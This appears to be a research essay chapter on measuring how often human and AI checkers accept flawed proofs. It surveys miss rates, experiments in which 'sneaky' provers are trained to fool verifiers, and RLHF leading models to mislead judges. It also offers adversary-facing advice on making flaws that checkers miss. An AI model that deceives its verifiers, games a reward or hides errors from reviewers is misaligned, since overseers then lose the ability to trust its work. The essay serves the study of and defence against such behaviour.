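A flaw is no use to an adversary unless the verifier misses it. The accepted-flaw rate b is the product of two numbers: how often honest writers produce a flawed argument, and how often the checker accepts one. The second is easier to measure, because researchers can give people or language models arguments whose flaws they already know. We can call it the miss rate. A checker with a miss rate of 30% accepts three flawed arguments in ten. It will also have a false-rejection rate, the share of sound arguments that it turns down. (Some papers call accepting a flawed proof a "false positive" and others call it a "false negative", so the figures below use these plainer terms.)

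Many tests measure how many known errors a checker mentions, which can be quite different from the miss rate, or how often the checker accepts a flawed argument. A reviewer may overlook a paper's fatal error but reject the paper for another reason, or notice the error and still recommend publication.

### What mathematicians accept

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, although the subject was elementary for all of them. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after seeing a reason that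 other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

This last result suggests that they may have considered the gap acceptable, since readers who had simply missed it would often concede when somebody pointed it out. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today don't share a single standard of validity. This complicates any attempt to measure b, because somebody has to decide which arguments are flawed.

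Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement. They showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid.

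If mathematicians disagree mainly about unusual arguments, making a prover write conventional proofs would avoid many disputes. But that wouldn't mean readers can find errors in conventional proofs. People who correctly agree that some proofs are sound may also wrongly agree that a flawed one is, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

Agreement is also harder to reach on new research. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own work and AI systems attempt them. In the latest round, two or three mathematicians refereed each attempt. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, started with 39 of these attempts to build a test for AI checkers. They dropped one of the four AI systems, whose proofs each had many errors. From the rest, they kept the 16 proofs that every referee thought needed major revision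 or that every referee thought essentially flawless. If each system had submitted about the same number, the referees reached a clear common verdict on only a little over half of the other three systems' proofs.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test of human checkers, with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent all three to each reviewer. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They did worse on the minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives averages of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, with 418 to 522 reviewers per paper.

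A reviewer who misses 70% of the errors could accept far fewer than 70% of the papers if each paper contains several errors. If the reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all nine in a paper is only about 5%. But an adversary would include just one error, and the reviewer would have a 71% chance of missing it.

The 5% is probably too low, because some reviewers must have been much more thorough than others. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, but it would have been at most about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally careful. The less thorough reviewers would have found no errors more often than this simple model predicts.

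The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the trial did not assign patients to treatments fairly. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. So a good number of reviewers seem to have noticed a major error and still not recommended rejection. The counts understate what some reviewers could have found because, as Houghton notes, some recommended rejection before identifying every error. Others may have been unfamiliar with randomised trials.

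Training the reviewers helped a little. They were part of a randomised trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), in which one group attended a workshop, another received a self-taught package and a third got no training. According to the non-profit ASAPbio, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper contained errors, so the trial can't show whether they would also have rejected more good papers. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

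Errors in medical trials are quite different from invalid steps in a proof, because a reviewer of a trial often has to notice that something is missing, while a reader can check a proof from the page alone. The BMJ figures are therefore better evidence about how carefully people review than about how well mathematicians find flaws.

### Language models on withdrawn and corrected papers

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* tested five models from 2025 on papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of a specific error. The test used 245 papers, about half in mathematics, from a collection of 1,225. Each model read each paper once, without web access, and listed up to five critical problems. A list counted as a hit only if two judges, o3 and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that it included the error the author had admitted. The five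 tested models included o3 and an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with hits on 48.2% of papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the source text. Its hit rate on the PDFs would have been 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, but 50.2% with o3 as the only judge. The lower figure is more believable, because Gemini sometimes assumed a connection without evidence. In one case, it called an unnumbered equation "extremely likely" to be the equation 13 that the author had mentioned.

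Although o3's hit rate was 48%, it listed an average of 4.8 problems per paper out of a maximum of five, so a rule that rejected any paper with a listed problem would have rejected nearly all of them. The judges confirmed only 29.5% of those problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found nothing wrong with 64.9% of the PDFs, so the same rule would have accepted about two-thirds of the papers, all of which their own authors had withdrawn. It reported problems much more often when it read the source text, so trouble reading PDFs may explain some of this. The test included no sound papers, so it doesn't give a false-rejection rate for any model.

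Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested systems that write full peer reviews on the same test set. Their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, named the admitted error in 16.11% of papers, or 26.07% if similar complaints also counted. The best of three earlier systems reached 9.00% by the strict count and 18.48% by the looser one. These results are much lower than o3's, but the systems were asked to write whole reviews rather than only find errors. Teo and colleagues' reviewing agent also read at most ten pages of main text, while the median paper in the set has 14.

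AI checkers are improving quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 known errors, and the best model at the time found 21.1% of the errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested a newer model on the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that had errors in proofs or equations. A single call to the model caught more than half of the 29 errors in those papers.

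Even so, many errors remain hard to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had posted a note about a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. The papers contained 109 such errors. They ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each paper and combined its findings, which still missed about 40% of the errors with either of two methods. The model also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

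### Verdicts on research proofs

To estimate a miss rate properly, a test needs both sound and flawed arguments, and a verdict on each. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, of which experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. The AI systems were trying to solve the problems, not to deceive anyone, so the proofs resemble samples from an imitator more than human mistakes.

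Sun compared three simple checkers with an agent that must write a longer derivation of each step and list what the derivation takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside and which routine rules it uses. The agent can approve a step only if every outside result has a proof or a precise source. If it finds a possible flaw, it checks again whether the flaw is real. It accepts a proof once it has approved every step, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or after five attempts in a row without progress. The table gives averages over three runs. To get credit for rejecting a flawed proof, a checker also had to identify a faulty step.

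| Checker | Flawed proofs missed, out of 10 | Sound proofs rejected, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one prompt for the whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, step-level agent | 0 | 3 |

The simple GPT-5.4 checker missed about 23% of the flawed proofs and rejected about 24% of the sound ones. According to Sun, the flawed proofs it accepted presented false claims from areas of mathematics where the model's knowledge was weak, in a rigorous and plausible format. This closely matches what the objection predicts.

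The agent caught all ten flawed proofs, but this is limited evidence that it rarely misses flaws, since a checker that misses 25% of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", but suspects that the model may have learned from online material about these problems.

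Barkallah and colleagues used 16 refereed proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed, with 24 errors in total. In this test, a checker got credit only if it gave the right reason. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in a single run on the original text, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked each module separately. About three-quarters of its objections were correct with either method. The researchers had removed the proofs on which referees gave no clear common verdict, so the remaining errors may be easier than usual to recognise.

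### How a model comes to accept a wrong step

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found two common patterns in cases where AI checkers had approved flawed solutions to olympiad problems. In one, the checker copies the faulty reasoning word for word and declares it valid. In the other, it identifies a gap, fills it with its own argument, and approves the proof as if the writer had supplied that argument.

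People probably fill gaps like this too. Readers of mathematics routinely have to fill in omitted steps, because a proof that omitted nothing would be unreadable. A cooperative reader assumes that a gap in a competent-looking proof can be filled, and is usually right.

One of Barkallah and colleagues' examples contains a wrong step that is easy to miss. A solution to an olympiad problem proves that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. But the set {1, −2} satisfies the proved condition, and its members have different signs. The checker caught the mistake after the rewriting had placed the earlier result next to its later use. In the full solution the two were separate, and a reader who only roughly remembered the first might have accepted the second.

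Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models on proofs that human experts had graded. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but the average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Nearly all of the smaller models' extra mistakes were therefore the kind that helps a dishonest prover, which matters because the verifier in a proof system is usually the weaker party. Some of the accepted flaws were probably minor, because Naik and colleagues counted any proof with less than full marks as flawed in two of their three data sets.

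### The price of a stricter verifier

A verifier that rejects every argument has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Making a verifier stricter moves it toward this extreme, so any such change should be judged by how many more sound arguments the verifier rejects for each additional flaw it catches.

One way to control a verifier's strictness is to ask the model for its verdict on a proof many times and reject the proof if the number of rejection votes reaches a threshold. Flawed proofs tend to get more rejection votes than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. A low threshold catches most flawed proofs but also rejects sound proofs that got a few rejection votes. Raising the threshold accepts those sound proofs, along with flawed proofs that got the same number of votes. Asking more times measures each proof's rejection rate more accurately but doesn't remove the overlap.

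The prompt has a similar effect. Naik and colleagues tried a prompt that required a strict step-by-step evaluation, and miss rates fell almost to zero for most models. But the models rejected so many sound proofs that their accuracy, averaged over sound and flawed proofs, also fell, by 27.3% for GPT-5.2. The researchers then searched for prompts that would help the smaller GPT-OSS-120B find specific kinds of error. With some of these prompts used alone, the model rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. They got better results by having the model judge each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepting the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of olympiad proofs, the miss rate and the false-rejection rate were then both 14%.

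Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, fixed the false-rejection rate and asked how many flawed proofs a verifier could catch. They had in mind a mathematician with hundreds of AI-written attempts at an open problem, for whom rejecting the one correct proof would be a serious loss. Their system, OSVerify, has two parts. One splits the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes as many possible errors as it can, and the other judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

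The next table shows the miss rates on their research-level test set for different limits on how many sound proofs the verifier may reject. The researchers chose fairly weak models to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the verifier to solve.

| Verifier | No sound proofs rejected | Up to 5% rejected | Up to 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, single verdict | 100% | 100% | 57% |
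| GPT-5 mini, voting | 81% | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify with a trained judge of errors | 42% | 38% | 37% |

The 100% figures mean that only accepting every proof met the limit. The results with no false rejections are also unstable because they depend on the one sound proof that looks most suspicious. They varied by about 25 points for GPT-5 mini with OSVerify. The researchers did not address how to choose the threshold in advance, which a developer would have to do. The trained version did far better on problems from the Putnam, a university competition, where it missed about 10% with a 5% limit. Research proofs are harder, and it had never trained on them.

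Some false rejections come from a lack of specialist knowledge rather than excessive strictness. Sun's agent rejected a valid proof that divides by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so the division isn't always allowed, but experts in that area assume positive diagonals without saying so. A verifier that required every assumption to be stated would reject a lot of ordinary professional writing, but accepting any unstated assumption that experts might plausibly share would let an adversary hide a false one.

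### Planted and natural errors

Researchers like planted errors because they know exactly where each one is, but these errors have a serious weakness as a test of honest-looking flaws. When someone changes one statement in a correct paper, the rest of the paper still fits the original statement. A checker can then find the error by noticing that two passages disagree, without understanding either very well. An author who makes an honest mistake, however, believes it and writes the rest of the paper to fit it.

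Teo and colleagues tested their system on planted errors and on withdrawn papers. They used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 machine-learning papers. The system found more than 70% of those contradicting a paper's main claim, and fewer of those about minor details. On the withdrawn papers, it found 16% or 26% of the errors, depending on how they were counted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, and the 70% came from combining four reviews. But the planted errors were also less natural. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences.

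Subtle errors take some effort to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too basic to challenge the models. Making the errors subtle enough required deleting text as well as altering it, for example by removing a key clause. A deletion leaves no false statement for a checker to find. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of planted errors, found that the errors GPT-5 inserted were generally harder to identify than those Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted, although some of the inserted errors may not have been real errors.

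Human reviewers also do poorly on problems that weren't planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. The rate was higher, around 30%, for the major errors planted in the BMJ papers, possibly because a reporting deficiency may be much less serious than a planted major error.

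Tests on natural errors can only include errors that somebody found, and those are probably easier to find than those still undetected. A checker that catches half of the known errors may therefore catch far fewer than half of all errors.

For an adversary, the practical lesson is to copy honest mistakes instead of damaging correct proofs.

### More time or a better method

Checkers might miss these flaws only because they are in a hurry. The obvious test would be to give the same mathematicians the same flawed proofs with and without a time limit, but nobody seems to have done this. Kirchner and colleagues' human judges had a time limit, but they were checking the work of provers trained to mislead. Bergman found many errors that referees had missed, which suggests that care makes a big difference, but he was an expert in the field, so we can't attribute this to time alone.

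According to ASAPbio, training in the BMJ trial had no effect on how long reviewers took. The trained reviewers still found more errors, at least for a while, which suggests that they were looking in better places.

The evidence from AI checkers is similar. A model can spend more time on a proof by checking it repeatedly. Suppose each check misses 30% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the verifier accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. If the checks were independent, the verifier would miss fewer than one in 10,000 flawed proofs but reject 57% of correct ones. But repeated checks by one model tend to miss the same flaws. When Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 several times on the original text of the 16 refereed proofs, the share of errors it found barely increased. On the rewritten proofs, that share rose from 66% to 71%.

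Asking the model to judge proposed errors instead of whole proofs helped more. When Nie and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge whole research proofs, it ranked a flawed proof as more suspect than a sound one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. Judging a proposed error is apparently much easier than finding it. A verifier should therefore benefit from helpers that can point to suspicious steps, but a flaw that none of them propose will still go undetected.

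### Models that check their own family's work

A prover and a verifier that come from the same model may share blind spots. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report this in *QED*, based on building a system that writes proofs for open research problems. In their earliest attempts, the same model wrote each proof and checked it in a separate session, so the checker couldn't see how the writer had reached the argument. The checker still often missed subtle flaws. They give no rate and didn't compare it with a checker from another model family, so this is an observation from practice rather than an experiment.

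Their later results show that the problem can be avoided. In the finished system, GPT-5.5 both wrote the proofs and checked them using a fixed procedure. The verifier compared the theorem word by word with the original problem, looked up every citation, checked the overall structure, and then went through the steps one by one. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17.

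This is a direct observation of b, since none of the 214 candidates was both flawed and accepted. A true rate of up to about 1.4% would be consistent with this result if the candidates were independent, but many were successive attempts at the same problems. The writer could also read the verifier's objections before trying again, which would have made it easier to learn what the verifier lets through. It's therefore encouraging that all the accepted proofs were right, though the writer was trying to produce correct proofs. The result doesn't give a false-rejection rate for the other 197 candidates.

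Adding a verifier from another model family should help catch errors that models from the same family all miss. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different language models catch surprisingly different errors. An adversary would then have to find a flaw that every verifier misses.

### From a miss rate to b

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that 5% of honest replies to a question are flawed, and that the verifier accepts 40% of flawed arguments and rejects 5% of sound ones, as GPT-5 mini did with OSVerify on research proofs. Then

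b = 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

or 2%. The verifier accepts about 92% of all replies, and about one accepted reply in 46 is flawed. Someone who only ever deals with honest writers might be satisfied with that. An adversary who draws honest replies until one is both flawed and accepted needs 50 draws on average.

The same verifier would do much worse on a hard research problem where 90% of the replies are flawed. Even with the same miss rate and false-rejection rate, b would be 36%, and about four out of five accepted replies would be wrong. A miss rate measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to b on another.

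Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the miss rate was measured on the kind of flaws that the honest writers produce. Writers usually check their work before they submit it and remove the most obvious flaws. The remaining flaws are harder to find than those in a first draft, so a miss rate measured on first drafts would give too low a value for b.

An average miss rate also doesn't show that some flaws are much harder to catch than others. In Sun's test, all three simple checkers repeatedly accepted one flawed proof, the first of two attempts at problem 7 by an AI system called Aletheia. GPT-5.4 missed 23% of the flawed proofs on average, but an adversary who had noticed that this proof was usually accepted could have submitted it every time.

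## Experiments with provers trained to mislead a verifier

An adversary can train a prover on a verifier's verdicts to find wrong arguments that the verifier accepts, rather than wait for an honest writer to make a useful mistake. If a penalty also keeps the prover close to human writing, we might expect it to make subtle errors, because the penalty for gibberish would be too high. Experiments partly confirm this. Trained provers do move towards smaller flaws, but this seems to be mainly because the verifier learns to reject cruder ones.

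### One model in two roles

Kirchner and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024. They used models from the GPT-4 family that are now old, and grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. One large model played both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, depending on its instructions. The sneaky prover was told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and that it would get negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. Since it was told to be subtle from the start, the interesting question is whether training made it better at this.

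Each round of training went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the prover wrote a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and the verifier scored them.
3. A solution that scored below the batch average earned −1. One that scored above it earned the difference if its answer suited the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), and lost the difference if not.
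4. Reinforcement learning made the rewarded solutions more likely, while the small KL penalty pulled the prover back towards the human-like writing of its starting model.

Only the verifier's training data changed from one round to the next. The sneaky prover in round 4 kept nothing learned in round 3, so any difference between the flaws the two provers produced comes from the verifiers they were trained against.

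### Smaller flaws and a tougher verifier

In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. In a solution from late in the fourth round (round 3, counting from zero), the sneaky prover adds up the areas correctly but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, giving four gallons instead of three and $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

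Not all the late solutions were this good. Another from the same stage gives November 11 days, works out 28 − 11 as 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. The verifier gave this one a high score too.

To measure the trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, which means the flaws took up less of the text. But the lowest rating in each flawed solution stayed very low, so GPT-4, a stronger reader than the verifier, could still find the bad step.

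People with little time did worse. Ten contractors, given one minute per solution, judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell in later rounds. The researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could have caused the whole decline, and any learning would have made the decline look smaller. A later study with 75 contractors avoided this problem by using a random order, but it left out the sneaky solutions, so there is no reliable measurement of how well people catch them.

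The verifier also improved. The researchers tested it by training new provers solely to attack it, which shared no weights with a helpful prover. Two kinds of attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones. A third rewarded the attacker only for a high score, and counted as successful if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. In general, attacks on the verifiers of later rounds needed more training steps. After the first round, verifiers whose initial training used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's resisted all three attacks for the full 8,000 steps the researchers tried. When the verifiers' initial training used a thousandth as much, two of the attacks kept working until round 4.

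This is good news for defenders, though an attack that fails in 8,000 steps might work in 80,000. A bigger verifier didn't always help, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

### What the closeness penalty did

The KL penalty probably contributed little to the shift to local flaws. Kirchner and colleagues used the same small coefficient in every experiment, and in two of them the penalty clearly failed to keep the text human-like. When they rewarded a prover only for right answers, without a verifier, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible. With the smallest verifier, a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover padded its solutions with sentences like "Let us define some useful concepts" and answered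 a question about someone's age in dollars.

In the successful runs, the prose stayed readable because the verifier was good enough to give nonsense low scores. The experiment is therefore evidence about training against an improving verifier. It didn't test a strict penalty, so it doesn't show what effect one would have.

### When the verifier learns style

The game has a weakness that is directly relevant to the indistinguishability restriction. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so any feature that distinguishes the two roles also predicts correctness. For example, if the helpful prover numbers its steps and the sneaky one writes in paragraphs, the verifier can score nearly perfectly by rejecting paragraphs, without checking any arithmetic. It will then accept wrong solutions from the next sneaky prover that numbers its steps.

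Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. They measured the chance of it ranking a random sneaky solution as more suspicious than a random helpful one, where guessing gives 0.5. This chance rose to nearly 1 during the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last.

They also tried a different reward that gave the prover a fixed penalty whenever its answer didn't suit its role. Under that reward, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suggest that this separation limited the verifier's improvement. This is plausible, but the two rewards differ in other ways, and the researchers may not have tuned the second one well.

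If they are right, an indistinguishability restriction would help during training. When the helpful and sneaky provers write alike, a verifier can improve only by finding errors. This restriction is also weaker than the one in the original proposal, because the sneaky prover has to resemble the helpful prover, and neither has to resemble a human.

In use, by contrast, requiring every text to look normal hurts the verifier, because it removes odd style as a clue that something may be wrong. This matters little against a capable adversary, which would clean up its style anyway. It matters more with a model that misleads by accident and has no incentive to hide the signs.

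### Separating the solver from the explainer

Training a prover to write checkable solutions made it worse at mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved about 60% of the problems, against about 80% for one trained only to be right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026), Kim and Lee proposed dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver is trained to get right answers and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, and has to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator tries to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. It receives the right answer in advance, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answers are wrong.

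Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier commits first, the players' strategies in this game are an equilibrium if and only if the translator keeps the solver's answers and the protocol is complete and sound. As in earlier versions of the game, the proof assumes ideal players, and real networks are not ideal.

The experiment used a solver and translators built on Llama 2 7B and a verifier built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong arguments in the second round than in the first.

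The gap between 57% and 22% probably overstates the benefit of the split. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. They ran only two rounds, did no study with human readers, and didn't report how subtle the sneaky translator's errors were.

Still, the design has two possible advantages for anyone who wants honest-looking arguments. A developer could restrict only the translator and leave the solver's reasoning unrestricted, which might reduce accuracy only slightly. The design may also weaken the style shortcut, because the solver is wrong on about 43% of problems and the faithful translator has to argue for those answers too, so the verifier gets right and wrong answers in the same style. The drawback is that "faithful" here refers only to the final answer. The translator might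 give a different argument from the one that led the solver to that answer, possibly a more convincing one.

### Changing one step at a time

Later projects trained sneaky models to spoil a single step of a correct solution, which comes closer to a subtle error as defined here. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepted a spoiled step only if a solver reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the spoiled one. The sneaky model earned a reward if the step passed this test and a critic failed to notice the error. A KL penalty kept the sneaky model close to its starting point.

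Over two rounds, the share of attempts that did enough damage rose from 21.5% to 33.6%, and the share of damaging steps that the original critic missed rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. Multiplying these rates gives the share of attempts that both ruined the solution and got past that critic, which rose from about 4% to about 10%. Retraining the critic reversed much of this gain. The sneaky model from the first round fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time and the retrained critic 13.2% of the time.

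Which of these results matters more depends on whether the developer or the attacker adapts last. A developer who keeps collecting attacks and retraining can hope for something like the second result. A deployed verifier that no longer changes is in the same position as the original critic, and the attacker can keep practising on it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combined a KL penalty with explicit rules for how close a spoiled step had to stay to the original. The spoiled step had to be between half and twice as long as the original, differ from it in at most about 35% of its characters, and score within a set range on a measure of similarity in meaning. One example follows the sneaky model through training on a problem about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After the first roll, the odd numbers double if the result was odd, and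 the even numbers halve if it was even. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

- After 500 training steps, the sneaky model claims that the die has three odd numbers, although it lists only two.
- After 1,000, it misreads the rule and doubles every number when the first roll is odd.
- After 3,000, it correctly finds a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then averages them to get 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

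The last error is much subtler than the first, the kind of mistake a student might make. The closeness rules were the same at every stage, so they can't explain the change. As in the grade-school experiment, the pressure came from a verifier that was learning. But this is a single example that the researchers picked, and they report no measure of subtlety over the whole run.

Their verifier also continued to miss errors where a theorem is used though its conditions don't hold, a common failure in published mathematics. In one case, a model that was trying to solve the problem correctly had to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. It used the alternating series test, which requires the sign to change at every term. Here the sign stays the same for longer and longer runs, but the verifier accepted the argument. The paper's comment that the series converges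 conditionally is also wrong. For every k, the terms from n = k² up to the next square all have the same sign and add up to about 2 in absolute value, so the running total keeps moving up and down by about 2 and doesn't converge.

Juneja and colleagues suspect that their sneaky model was too small to produce errors of this kind. If so, the verifier had learned to catch the flaws that the sneaky model could produce, and a model not trained to mislead then made a kind of error the verifier had never seen in training. This supports the objection to relying on honest-looking text more directly than any of the sneaky model's successes does.

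*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested harder questions with a prover that had instructions to deceive but no training for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds of discussion. The smaller model accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 of 198 (9.1%) when the prover also knew that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but this difference could easily be due to chance. These rates are low, but they are only an adversary's starting point before any training.

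### Misleading without meaning to

A prover can learn what its verifier misses without being given a sneaky role. Developers routinely train models to produce answers that a judge approves of, and a wrong answer that wins approval earns the same reward as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increased people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making them more correct. People also made more mistakes judging the answers after this training.

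*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the same effect with an AI judge on grade-school problems. A small Qwen model, which was never told to mislead, wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou restricted how much the model could reason to keep its accuracy low and leave plenty of room for errors. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

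We can calculate the accepted-flaw rate, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted, from these results. Before training, about 79% of answers were wrong and the judge accepted 65% of those, giving a rate of about 51%. After training, the rate was about 72%. The wrong answers that got through were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with bad arithmetic rather than strange strings. They also fooled judges that weren't used in the training. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

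When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the drift occurred in only three of five runs. The shortcuts can also be in the style rather than the content. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues attribute 43% of the reward gains under a similar kind of training to stylistic tricks.

Zhou also found an effective defence, which was to make the judge write down its own answer first, with the prover's solution still in view. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject the prover's if unsure. But this defence works best when the judge can solve the problems itself and so has little need for a prover. The judge in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a test on programming problems, the same rule made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its own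 solutions were wrong.

### Would human-like text remove the problem?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to some AI developers' plan to have AI agents take over more and more of the research on making AI safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that such research could look convincing and be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Their abstract gives four reasons why its errors may be harder to catch than those in human research. An indistinguishability restriction would deal with some of these much better than others.

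Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Requiring the prover's text to be indistinguishable from honest writing doesn't prevent this, because honest writing also contains mistakes that reviewers miss.

However, training can raise the share of flaws that reviewers miss without adding any flaws. Suppose 4% of drafts contain a flaw that reviewers would catch and 1% contain one they would miss. If training corrects only the first group, reviewers go from missing a fifth of the flaws to missing all of them, but the accepted-flaw rate is still 1%. That rate rises only if training also produces new flaws that reviewers miss. Zhou's model did this, so the risk is real, but a high miss rate alone doesn't prove that training has added flaws.

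**Alien mistakes.** AI agents may make errors that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Requiring human-like text addresses this reason best, but it would still miss one of Bowkis and colleagues' own examples. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A check on style wouldn't catch this, because the file name is ordinary text and only the decision to use it there is unusual. A restriction would have to compare whole decisions in context with those of human researchers.

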